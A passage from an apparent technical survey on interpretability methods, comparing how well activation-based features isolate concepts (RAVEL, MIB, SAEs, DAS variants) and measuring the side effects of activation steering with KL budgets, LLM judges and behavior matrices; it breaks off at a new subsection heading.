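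Neither safeguard rules out a dormant route. The feed-forward direction in GPT-2 passed both, since it was linear and its effect carried over to new names. Another control is to repeat the whole training procedure on a copy of the model with random weights in the layer under study. If swaps succeed about as often in that copy, the original score is weak evidence about what the model learned.

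## How the strength of an intervention trades against isolation

Methods that train on the results of interventions score highest on RAVEL, and principal components score lowest. Huang and colleagues compared the methods in 2024 on Llama-2-7B, now an old model. They advise rerunning the benchmark on any new model, because a different architecture or training procedure could favor a different method. The table gives Disentangle scores in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

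| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation replaced | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention with no effect would score about 48 percent. On unseen entities, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the adversarial probe (RLAP) therefore do about as well as no intervention, principal components do worse, and MDAS does 12 points better.

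MDAS's lead over DAS comes mainly from cities. On unseen entities, it scores 11.3 points higher than DAS for cities, 5.3 for laureates and 4.2 for occupations, but 0.2 lower for physical objects and 2.3 lower for verbs. For the past tense of verbs, DAS has a Cause score of 92.0 percent and an Iso score of 11.9 percent, while MDAS has 1.2 and 88.4 percent. DAS changes both the past tense and the singular, while MDAS changes almost nothing. The past tense "expanded" and the singular "expands" both follow from the spelling of "expand", so the model may be unable to take one from a new verb while keeping the other from the original verb.

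Cities are also the only entity type for which MDAS scores lower on unseen templates than on unseen entities (70.6 against 73.4 percent). This is largely due to the language feature, whose Cause score is 51.7 percent for unseen cities in training templates but only 20.0 percent for training cities in unseen templates. The feature therefore seems to depend on the wording of the training prompts about language.

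### Different failures behind similar totals

The next table splits the scores for unseen cities into their two parts, averaged over the six attributes.

| Method | Iso | Cause | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.7 |
| SAE | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| RLAP | 51.6 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| DBM | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| MDBM | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| MDAS | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 |

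DAS and MDBM have almost the same total score. DAS changes the target more often than any other method, but it also changes about half of the other answers. MDBM is moderately good at both changing the target and preserving the other answers. MDAS preserves far more of the other answers than DAS, but its Cause score is 16 points lower.

Principal components do badly on both parts. Their features for the six attributes overlap heavily. If the features were identical, each swap would have the same result whichever attribute was the target, and the model would give the base city's value in 35.2 percent of cases, the source city's value in 42.2 percent, and neither in at least 22.6 percent. So besides copying too much from the source city, swapping the components probably also damages the activation, as replacing the whole activation does.

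The SAE's average combines very different results for different attributes. Its country feature has a Cause score of 70.0 percent and an Iso score of 40.4, so intervening on it usually changes a city's country but often changes other attributes too. For the other five attributes, the Cause scores are between 5.0 and 21.2 percent and the Iso scores between 82.5 and 93.3, so intervening on those features changes very little. The tuning may have favored such features, because Huang and colleagues chose the hyperparameters with the best scores on development data, and a feature that does almost nothing has a Disentangle score close to 50 percent.

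### How the size of a feature moves the scores

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of coordinates that each method swaps, from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. Swapping more coordinates generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

Methods that only rotate the activation or select entries from it have the same scores at both ends of this curve. If we swap no coordinates, the Cause score is close to 0 and the Iso score is close to 100 percent. If we swap all of them, these methods all replace the whole activation, so they get the same two scores. They differ only when we swap some of the coordinates. The SAE is an exception because its reconstruction error changes the activation even when we swap nothing.

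In the city example with three axes, the scores depend heavily on which directions we swap first. Suppose we want to change the continent and add principal components in order of variance. Swapping only the first component, which holds the prompt format, gives a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. Adding the second component changes the scores to 1 and 0.2, and adding the third changes them to 1 and 0.32. If we start with the true continent axis instead, both scores are 1. They stay at 1 when we add the format axis, and the Iso score falls to 0.32 when we then add the language axis.

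On RAVEL, MDAS reached a high Disentangle score with about 4 percent of the dimensions, although it usually scored even higher with larger subspaces on the development data. Principal components usually needed about half of the dimensions to reach their best score.

### Choosing a point for a given use

To compare methods and sizes, we can plot each combination as a point, with its Cause score on one axis and its Iso score on the other. The points worth considering are those that no other point beats on both scores, and they form the frontier. Among the seven results for cities, MDAS beats PCA, the SAE and RLAP on both scores, which leaves DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS on the frontier.

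DBM and MDBM are also a poor compromise between Cause and Iso, because a mixture of MDAS and DAS would score higher than either of them on both. Using MDAS for a random three quarters of the interventions and DAS for the rest would give an average Cause score of 61.1 percent and an average Iso score of 80.2 percent. In practice, one would look for a subspace with intermediate scores instead of choosing between the methods at random.

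The choice between DAS and MDAS depends on how much side effects matter. DAS scores 15.9 points higher than MDAS on Cause but 38.5 points lower on Iso, so it is better only if a point of Cause matters more than about 2.4 times as much as a point of Iso.

Suppose that the aim is to change one fact about a city and keep the other five, and that all six matter equally. With MDAS, the expected number of correct answers is

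0.571 + 5 × 0.898 = 5.06

With DAS, the average number of correct attributes out of six is only 3.30. Without any intervention it is about 4.86, because the model answers 97.1 percent of the city prompts correctly and only the target is wrong. By this count, MDAS is the only one of the seven methods that does better than no intervention, by about 0.2 attributes. The Disentangle score makes the gain look larger because it gives the target as much weight as the other five attributes together.

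These averages also don't show how often all six answers are right for the same city. If the errors were independent, MDAS would get all six right in about 33 percent of cases (0.571 × 0.898⁵), and DAS in about 3 percent. The errors are probably not independent, so these figures are rough.

DAS is the better choice if a researcher only wants to know whether an activation contains an attribute that the model can use, because side effects matter little then. A researcher who can tolerate only limited side effects could set a minimum Iso score and, among the methods that meet it, choose the one with the highest Cause score. With a minimum of 85 percent, only MDAS qualifies.

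All seven points come from settings that Huang and colleagues tuned for the Disentangle score. A smaller DAS subspace might isolate an attribute much better while only slightly weakening the intervention's effect. Anyone who weighs effect and isolation differently should therefore compare all the subspace sizes again on development data.

### Results on newer models

In the MIB benchmark, from April 2025, Mueller and colleagues repeated the test for three city attributes with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They selected neurons, principal components and SAE entries with a trained mask instead of RAVEL's classifier. They trained DAS on prompts about all three attributes, so its closest counterpart in RAVEL is MDAS.

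Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, added a method that uses different directions in different parts of activation space. Their mixture of factor analyzers divides the space into regions. Region k has a center μₖ and a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ, which describe how activations vary around the center:

h = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Given an activation, the method computes the probability rₖ that it belongs to each region and its coordinates zₖ there. The reconstruction adds up the regions, weighted by these probabilities:

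h ≈ Σ rₖ(μₖ + Wₖzₖ)

One region of Llama-3.1-8B's activations centers on the word "National". Moving along one of the region's directions makes words for sports leagues more likely, and moving along another makes words for committees more likely. PCA would have to fit one set of directions to all the activations. For the benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask to select among the regions' centers and local directions.

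The table gives the accuracy at the best layer, in percent. An intervention with no effect would score 50.

| What the swap replaces | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Selected SAE entries | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
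| Selected neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected local coordinates | 86 | 60 | 64 | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS subspace | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

Principal components did worse than neurons in all six columns. For country and language, they were no more than one point better than replacing the whole activation. SAE entries beat neurons in two columns, by one point each. Using the best layer for each method inflates all the scores somewhat, so one-point differences mean little.

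The local coordinates beat principal components and SAE entries in all six columns, by 4 to 16 points, and beat neurons in five. They also slightly beat DAS on continents in Gemma. But the comparison with SAEs is not quite fair, because the SAEs were public ones for general text, while Shafran and colleagues fitted their regions to MIB's training prompts. They also took the other methods' scores from the MIB paper and tested their own method on the validation data.

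Shafran and colleagues limited the mask to the centers of the regions in Gemma to find out which part of the method mattered. The scores for the three city attributes changed by no more than about a point. On a multiple-choice task where the feature must hold the position of the right answer, the same limit lowered accuracy from 80 to 39 percent. A city's continent seems to depend on which region its activation is in, whereas the position of an answer seems to depend on finer variation within a region. Local coordinates may suit the city tasks because continents, countries and languages are all categories.

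The probability of belonging to a region is a non-linear function of the activation, and a flexible map like this may find information that the model does not use. This concern is greater for the non-linear extensions of DAS in the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe. The largest gain was for country, where the simpler extension raised the score at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 64 to 79 percent. If the extension found information that the model uses, then a good part of the entanglement remaining after DAS was due to the method.

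### Whether the method or the model is responsible

Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had difficulty separating latitude from longitude, and country from language, in Llama-2-7B. MDAS could not separate either pair, even though its training penalized side effects.

This agreement is evidence that the model stores the attributes together, because the methods have different training objectives. It isn't conclusive, because all five methods use linear coordinates and the activation at a single token, so they could all fail to separate the attributes for the same reason. HyperDAS, which can choose other tokens, separated city attributes better than MDAS did in Llama-3-8B.

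Correlation between attributes doesn't fully explain which pairs training could separate. It separated continent from language, which are clearly correlated, but not latitude from longitude, which are one of the least correlated pairs in RAVEL. One possible reason is that the answers for latitude and longitude are both numbers, so the model may handle the two questions in similar ways. Another is that few training cities have exactly the same longitude, so training may find a feature that identifies the city instead of one that measures how far east it is. Such a feature would also carry latitude. MDAS has its lowest Cause scores for latitude (47.6 percent) and longitude (46.0 percent), which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

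Differences between layers are better evidence about the model, because the method and the cities stay the same. The Iso score of the MDAS country feature rises between layers 8 and 16, and the Disentangle score is highest at layer 16. Before layer 8, the features MDAS finds do not generalize to unseen cities. So information about a city seems to become easier to separate as the model processes it, and a study of a single early layer would overestimate how entangled the model is.

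### Features that stay apart but have overlapping effects

City attributes are correlated in the world, and researchers can't vary them freely. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose concepts whose correlation they could control. They used a grammar to generate about 380,000 sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then trained several kinds of SAE on activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

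By the usual correlational measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most entries helped to predict only one concept, although it generally took about ten entries to predict a concept as well as possible. The team then took the entry that correlated best with each concept value, such as "positive sentiment", and set it to five times its maximum. A classifier on the model's last layer measured how the log odds of all the values changed. For each entry, they calculated

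selectivity = size of the change in the target / sum of the sizes of the changes in values of other concepts

The average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. The four concepts have eleven values in total, so the sum in the denominator has about eight terms. A selectivity of 0.25 therefore means a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means it was about 15 percent as large. The best entries were much more selective than the average, so some concepts could be changed with fairly small side effects.

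Correlated training data does not seem to be the main cause, because average selectivity rose in four of six cases when the team raised the correlation between two concept values in the SAEs' training data from 0.1 to 0.9. The way they chose the entries is a more likely cause. They selected entries that respond to a concept in the input, and other work on SAEs has found that these are often poor at controlling the output. Setting an entry to five times its maximum is also a strong intervention, which may push the activation far from anything the model normally computes.

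The entries barely interacted. When the team changed two of them at once, the effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Effects can add up perfectly even when every feature changes every concept. Suppose a concept's log odds equal b · h, where h is the activation. Adding u and v to h then changes the log odds by b · u + b · v, whatever u and v are. Additivity makes the combined effect predictable, but testing isolation requires measuring each feature's effect on the other concepts.

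### Models that mix concepts in their own answers

When an intervention has side effects, it is hard to tell whether the feature was badly chosen or the model is entangled. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, reduced this difficulty by first examining models' answers without any intervention. They asked whether language models confuse moral goodness with good grammar and with high prices.

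They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar for these 68 sentences had a correlation of only 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B's ratings and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B's. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to another about paying for clean water projects.

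Moral content influenced the grammar ratings, but grammatical errors had almost no influence on the moral ratings. The result was similar for a second set of sentences, which described the same actions with a cheap or expensive object in the background. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with human ratings of the action's morality, but at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the object's price.

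Not every model behaves like this. The grammar ratings of Qwen3 32B had a correlation of 0.04 with human moral ratings, although the correlation for its economic ratings was 0.34. Neither the number of parameters nor the width of the residual stream predicted the amount of confusion. For the number of parameters, the correlations were 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for economic value. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence against superposition as the cause, since a larger model should have less need to store concepts at small angles. But a larger model may also store more concepts, so the argument isn't decisive.

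The activations showed a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for each kind of value. The moral direction, for example, was computed from 48 morally good and 48 morally bad actions. They projected the 68 sentences about morality and grammar onto the moral and grammatical directions. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B, the two projections had a correlation of 0.75. The overlap appeared in both base and instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't require the later stages of training.

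On its own, the overlap could be an artifact of how the team built the directions. An intervention makes this less likely. Along the moral direction u, they reversed the activation's projection:

h′ = h − 2(u · h)u

Intervening at some middle layers made Qwen2.5-7B's grammar ratings agree better with people's. The correlation between its ratings of economic value and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change in the same way.

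The improvement is a little puzzling, because a full reversal should not help. Suppose a grammar rating is g + cm, where g is the true quality of the grammar, m is the morality of the action, and the two are uncorrelated. Reversing the moral part gives g − cm, which correlates with g exactly as well as g + cm does. The ratings can improve only if the intervention cancels part of m instead of reversing all of it. This is plausible, since the team changed one layer at a time and the model can carry moral information by other routes. Even so, the result supports the claim that moral information interferes with the other ratings inside the model, and it shows that someone who knows the interfering direction can reduce this effect.

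### Making the directions nearly perpendicular

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, propose to reduce side effects by training an SAE whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the directions in its dictionary, each with length one. If we add δfⱼ to an activation and read every entry by projection, then entry k changes by δ(fₖ · fⱼ). The unwanted changes have a total squared size of

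δ² Σ (fₖ · fⱼ)²

where the sum runs over every k other than j. Under simplifying assumptions, Miller and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model's output can depart from the output of a perfectly isolated intervention. This sum is one term of the limit, and the other is the interference that was already there. Smaller angles between directions therefore allow larger side effects.

The sum can't be very small for a large dictionary. The Welch bound implies that its average is at least d/m − 1 for d directions in m dimensions. Miller and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, so the average is at least 27.4. Random directions would give about 28.4, which is only slightly more. Each projection is typically about 0.02, but there are more than 65,000 of them. The penalty therefore can't make the directions much closer to perpendicular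 than random ones, but it can break up the groups of similar directions that ordinary training produces. The SAE also keeps only the 20 strongest entries for each activation, which removes most of the small unwanted readings.

Miller and colleagues added a penalty on the squared projections between directions while training the SAE. They inserted the SAE after layer 13, kept its directions fixed, and fine-tuned the language model around it on math problems. They did this with three penalty strengths and once without a penalty. They found 12 entries for male first names and swapped one name for another in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 cases.

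The new name appeared in the model's text in 74.9 percent of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2 percent without one. The share of correct solutions stayed about the same. This stable accuracy is weak evidence of isolation, because a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic, as the authors acknowledge.

They also measured isolation more directly, by how much of the original text survived the swap in the same order. The average was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. The confidence intervals for 0.763 and 0.773 overlap slightly. Isolation followed a similar pattern when measured by the difference between the SAE entries active before and after the swap. The two weaker penalties increased this difference, and the strongest reduced it from 0.222 to 0.214. The strongest penalty made the swaps clearly more effective,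 which would raise a Cause score, but improved isolation very little. The team trained only one SAE for each strength, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

Perpendicular directions do not necessarily represent separate concepts. Principal components are exactly perpendicular, yet in the city example the second component mixes continent with language. Mueller, Lee and colleagues warn that methods that optimize for perpendicular features may not recover independent mechanisms, because a feature's effects also depend on how later layers use it. In Miller and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning allowed the later layers to adapt to the new dictionary. Their results suggest that training can make a model easier to edit, but they are not evidence about how the original Gemma model stores names.

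## Side effects when directions steer free text

RAVEL can measure side effects exactly, because every city has the same six attributes with known values. Free text has no fixed list of attributes to check. If a researcher adds a direction to make a model more cheerful, its answers may also get longer, vaguer or less accurate, and nobody has decided in advance which of these properties should stay the same. Instead of the Iso score, researchers therefore measure how much the direction changes the model's predictions on unrelated text, and check whether the output is still fluent, whether it still follows the instruction, and whether the model shows other unintended behaviors.

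### Change in predictions on neutral text

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If p stands for the model's original next-token probabilities and q for its probabilities under steering, then

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are possible, each with probability 0.5, and that steering raises "yes" to 0.6. The divergence is

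0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020

Raising the probability of "yes" to only 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.005, a quarter as much, because the divergence grows with the square of the change when the change is small. The divergence is zero only if steering leaves the probabilities unchanged.

To compare two directions fairly, a researcher can adjust the strength of each until both produce the same average divergence on neutral sentences. Otherwise, one direction could seem to steer better just because it was applied more strongly. The shared average is called a KL budget.

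The average divergence doesn't show which predictions changed, and it can be small even when an important one did. If steering raises the probability of a rare word from 0.001 to 0.01, the divergence is about 0.007, roughly the same as for raising a probability from 50 to 56 percent. A dangerous answer could therefore become ten times as likely while the divergence stays within a modest limit. The neutral sentences may also not prompt the behavior that steering changes. For example, a direction that makes a model agree with its user's mistakes may barely affect how it continues an encyclopedia article.

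### The best detector and the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used a KL budget to test whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers best. They compared a family of directions,

w ∝ (S + kI)⁻¹ m

scaled to length one. Here m is the mean difference and S is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary around the average of their own group. The regularization strength k determines how much S matters. If k is very large, w points along m. If k is close to zero and S has an inverse, w is close to S⁻¹m, the Fisher discriminant, which gives less weight to directions along which members of the same group differ a lot.

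In the earlier example, the concept vectors were (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". If texts about cats and other texts are equally happy on average, and the strength of "happy" has a variance of 1 in both groups, the mean difference for "cat" is (1, 0). With k near zero, w points along (1, −0.75), the direction suited to reading "cat" without interference from "happy". With k = 0.5, the average variance per entry in S, w points along (1, −0.42). As k grows further, w approaches the direction of (1, 0), which is suited to adding "cat".

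Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 such directions at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed the directions for two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, from TruthfulQA answers and Yelp reviews. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve on held-out texts. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the rise in the log-probability of a true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

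For each model and concept, all the directions had the same budget on 200 Wikipedia sentences, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. These interventions are gentle, since raising the probability of "yes" from 50 to 53 percent in the yes-or-no example takes 0.0018 nats.

Detection was best when k was near the average variance in S, with an area of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was best when k was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the mean difference at the same KL.

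Geometry explains most of this gap. The detectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with m, and the budget allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as pushes along m. If only the part of a push along m affects the answer, the detector for truthfulness in Llama should have 38 percent of the mean difference's effect. The measured figure is 21 percent.

Sadeghi and Becker first computed the sentiment directions from the first 120 words of each review, but their steering prompts contained 24 words and the closing phrase. Sentiment looked like an exception in this setup because the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 percent larger effect. To remove the mismatch, they recomputed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that only the steering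 prompts had contained. The table gives steering effects as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The detector column uses k equal to the average variance. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best k on half of the held-out data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | Detector, original texts | Detector, matched texts | Best k, original texts | Best k, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
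| Truthfulness, Llama | 21 | 29 | 101 | 104 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25 | 19 | 110 | 108 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64 | 130 | 107 | 187 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76 | 22 | 131 | 103 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79 | 34 | 156 | 131 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100 | 54 | 127 | 99 |

With matched texts, the sentiment detectors steered much less well, and an intermediate direction kept its advantage only in Qwen. Truthfulness in Gemma showed the opposite pattern, mainly because removing the instruction cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19 nats. Even there, the best steering direction had a larger k than the best detector, as it did in all six matched comparisons and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The evidence that steering works best at a larger k than detection is therefore much stronger than the evidence for exactly which k steers best.

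These results, like Im and Li's, support steering with the mean difference rather than a classifier's weights. They don't show that the mean difference isolates a concept better, because it also includes correlated attributes whose effects may not show up in neutral sentences.

Detectors also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker converted directions from one model to another with linear maps fitted on neutral text. A converted detector kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own detector, while a converted mean difference kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect. The detector kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases. Part of the loss in steering may have occurred because the maps fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text.

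### Fluency and instruction following

A KL budget covers only the next token of neutral sentences, whereas users see whole answers to their requests. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used a language model to judge such answers. The judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for how well the answer expresses the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets

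3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

and an answer with a zero on any measure gets zero. Mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence therefore earns nothing if the answer ignores the question.

AxBench covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. It treats each concept as present or absent. Methods that need labels had 144 examples per concept. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of the test instructions and scored the answers to the other half. Prompting the model to include the concept steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that change activations, only ReFT-r1, a direction trained to make the model write about the concept, came close. The mean difference was one of the best detectors. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the mean difference at both detection and steering.

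The PCA baseline uses the first principal component of activations from texts that contain the concept, so it captures only how those texts differ from one another. This variation is useful if the concept has many possible values.

### Concepts with many values

The concept "animal" covers lions, salmon and butterflies, so a good representation of it should let a researcher steer toward many animals rather than just one. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues tested this in *MAXBENCH* (2026) for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each concept, they collected sentences that end with the name of an example, such as "salmon" for animals, and recorded the activation just before the name.

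Most of their methods represent a concept by an affine subspace, which is a subspace shifted away from zero. Its points have the form

s = b + Lq

where the columns of L are directions, q lists the coordinates along them, and the offset b is the average activation for the concept. To steer, Appapogu and colleagues draw random coordinates q and move the current activation h part of the way to the resulting point:

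h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

They reduce α as the text continues, so that the model can return to the user's request. The judge then gives the three AxBench scores and lists the animals the answers mention. A fourth score, for diversity, is high if the answers cover many animals and many kinds of animal about equally. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four, so a method that always makes the model write about dogs scores badly.

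The table gives averages over the six concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2. The paired mean differences span the differences between the average activations of a concept's values, such as lion minus horse. The single mean difference compares texts about the concept with other texts.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired mean differences with offset | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
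| Principal components with offset | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Random points around the offset | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Single mean difference | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Selected SAE entries | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The offset explains much of the difference between methods. Suppose animal activations cluster around (10, 0) and vary mainly along the second axis, and the current activation is (2, 6). With the offset, a sampled point could be (10, 1), and moving halfway there gives (6, 3.5). Without it, the same coordinates give (0, 1), and moving halfway gives (1, 3.5), so the first entry falls from 2 to 1 instead of rising toward 10. In all four models, the subspaces scored higher with the offset than without it.

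In Gemma-3-1B, sampling in random directions around the offset scored 1.39, not far below the subspaces, so the choice of directions mattered little. This baseline did much worse in the other models, where the random points seem to have damaged the text. Its fluency was only 0.27 in Qwen and 0.64 in Llama, compared with 1.75 and 1.83 for principal components. Knowing which directions activations normally vary along helps to avoid this damage.

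The single mean difference may be better than its score suggests. Its line passes through zero, and sampling draws positive and negative coordinates equally often, so about half the samples should push away from the concept. Ordinary steering uses only positive coordinates. Appapogu and colleagues also tried ordinary addition, but the answers often collapsed to a few examples of the concept.

Principal components do far better here than on RAVEL, but the task is easier for them. The activations all come from sentences about one concept, the offset produces much of the steering effect, and correlated attributes don't have to stay the same. A subspace for countries can also encode language and climate without lowering the score, as long as the answers remain relevant and fluent.

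Prompting performed best in the three larger models. It did badly in Gemma-3-1B because the answers, though almost perfectly fluent, often left out the concept. Prompting can also make a model follow the original instruction less closely. In Qwen, it scored 1.28 on this measure, below the 1.44 for principal components. Across all the steered outputs, higher concept scores were associated with lower instruction scores, so steering more strongly toward a concept tends to make the model follow the request less closely.

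### Effects on other behaviors

Steering can leave an answer fluent and relevant but change it in other ways that these scores don't measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering each of 67 behaviors, including concision, refusal and disclosing uncertainty, affects all the others. They used mean-difference directions in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the intended behavior.

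A behavior can change only if a prompt allows it to appear. Ong and colleagues wrote six sets of 16 prompts, ranging from coding problems and angry complaints to requests that sound harmful. For each direction, they found the range of strengths over which the text stayed coherent, then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths. A second language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. The researchers fitted a line to each behavior's scores to estimate how quickly it changes with the strength, and multiplied the slope by the width of the range to get one entry of the matrix. The full matrix required about 128,000 answers per model.

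Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, which amounts to about 22 to 33 side effects per direction. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. Some directions were much more selective than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent affected 9.

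Many of the side effects follow one axis, from short answers to elaborate ones, which accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in the matrix. Steering toward initiative therefore also makes answers more explanatory and less concise. Removing this axis leaves about half of the significant effects largely unchanged, so checking answer length isn't enough.

The side effect between two behaviors can also depend on which one the researcher steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors where steering either one significantly affects the other, 18 to 26 percent have effects with opposite signs.

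Cosine similarity, which is commonly used to compare steering directions, is the same in either order, so it can't predict that steering toward A will raise B while steering toward B lowers A. This can happen because the vector added to steer toward a concept can differ from the vector used to read it. Suppose that steering toward A adds (1, 0), steering toward B adds (0.8, 0.6), and the vectors used to read A and B are (1, −2) and (0.5, 1). Adding A's direction raises the reading of B by 0.5, but adding B's direction changes the reading of A by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The cosine similarity of the two steering directions is 0.8 both ways. In the experiments, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 percent.

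Ong and colleagues' forecasting method uses separate vectors for the two roles. They train a probe rⱼ for each behavior at a later layer, and a linear map W that predicts the activation at that layer from the one where steering takes place. Both come from unsteered text. The predicted effect of steering behavior i on behavior j is

(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering direction. This needs no steered answers, and it also works for target behaviors that the researchers could not steer.

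The method was tested on behaviors whose measured side effects had been held out, using only targets with reliable probes. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement with different prompts gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so most of the predictable variation remains unexplained. For the tenth of effects with the largest predictions, the method got the sign right in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign.

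The size of a side effect depends mostly on how sensitive the target behavior is. A behavior's average sensitivity to other steering directions identified the largest effects better than the forecasting method did, but measuring that sensitivity requires steering the model. The forecasts are good enough to help choose which behaviors to test first, but not to replace the tests. Much of the error seems to come from the probes, because replacing Wvᵢ with the true change in activation improved the predictions only slightly.

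The measurements also depend on the judging model. A second judge gave very similar scores, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but people's ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviors. The two language models could share a misunderstanding of a behavior.

### Steering only some prompts

One way to reduce side effects is to leave most prompts unsteered. Sadeghi and Becker tried this with a direction for "unknown", meant to make models say "I don't know" instead of giving wrong answers. They asked 4,000 factual questions and sampled five further answers to each. They excluded questions that any sample answered correctly. They called an error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did.

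Steering on every question turned 44 percent of uncertain errors into abstentions in Llama, 30 percent in Qwen and 18 percent in Gemma. It turned only 2 to 5 percent of confident errors into abstentions, so it helped least where a wrong answer is most convincing. The models also lost some correct answers, including 7.5 percent of them in Llama.

They then used a detector to choose which questions to steer, while still steering with the mean difference. In Llama, this cut the loss of correct answers to 2.5 percent, while still turning 29 percent of uncertain errors into abstentions. Steering every question more weakly, with the same loss of correct answers, would have turned 25 percent into abstentions. The advantage was larger in Qwen (25 versus 12 percent) and small in Gemma (17 versus 15 percent).

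A detector trained on activations may not be necessary. In Llama, choosing questions by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer caught 40 percent of uncertain errors but lost 3.4 percent of correct answers. In Qwen, the trained detector did better.

### Filtering the vector

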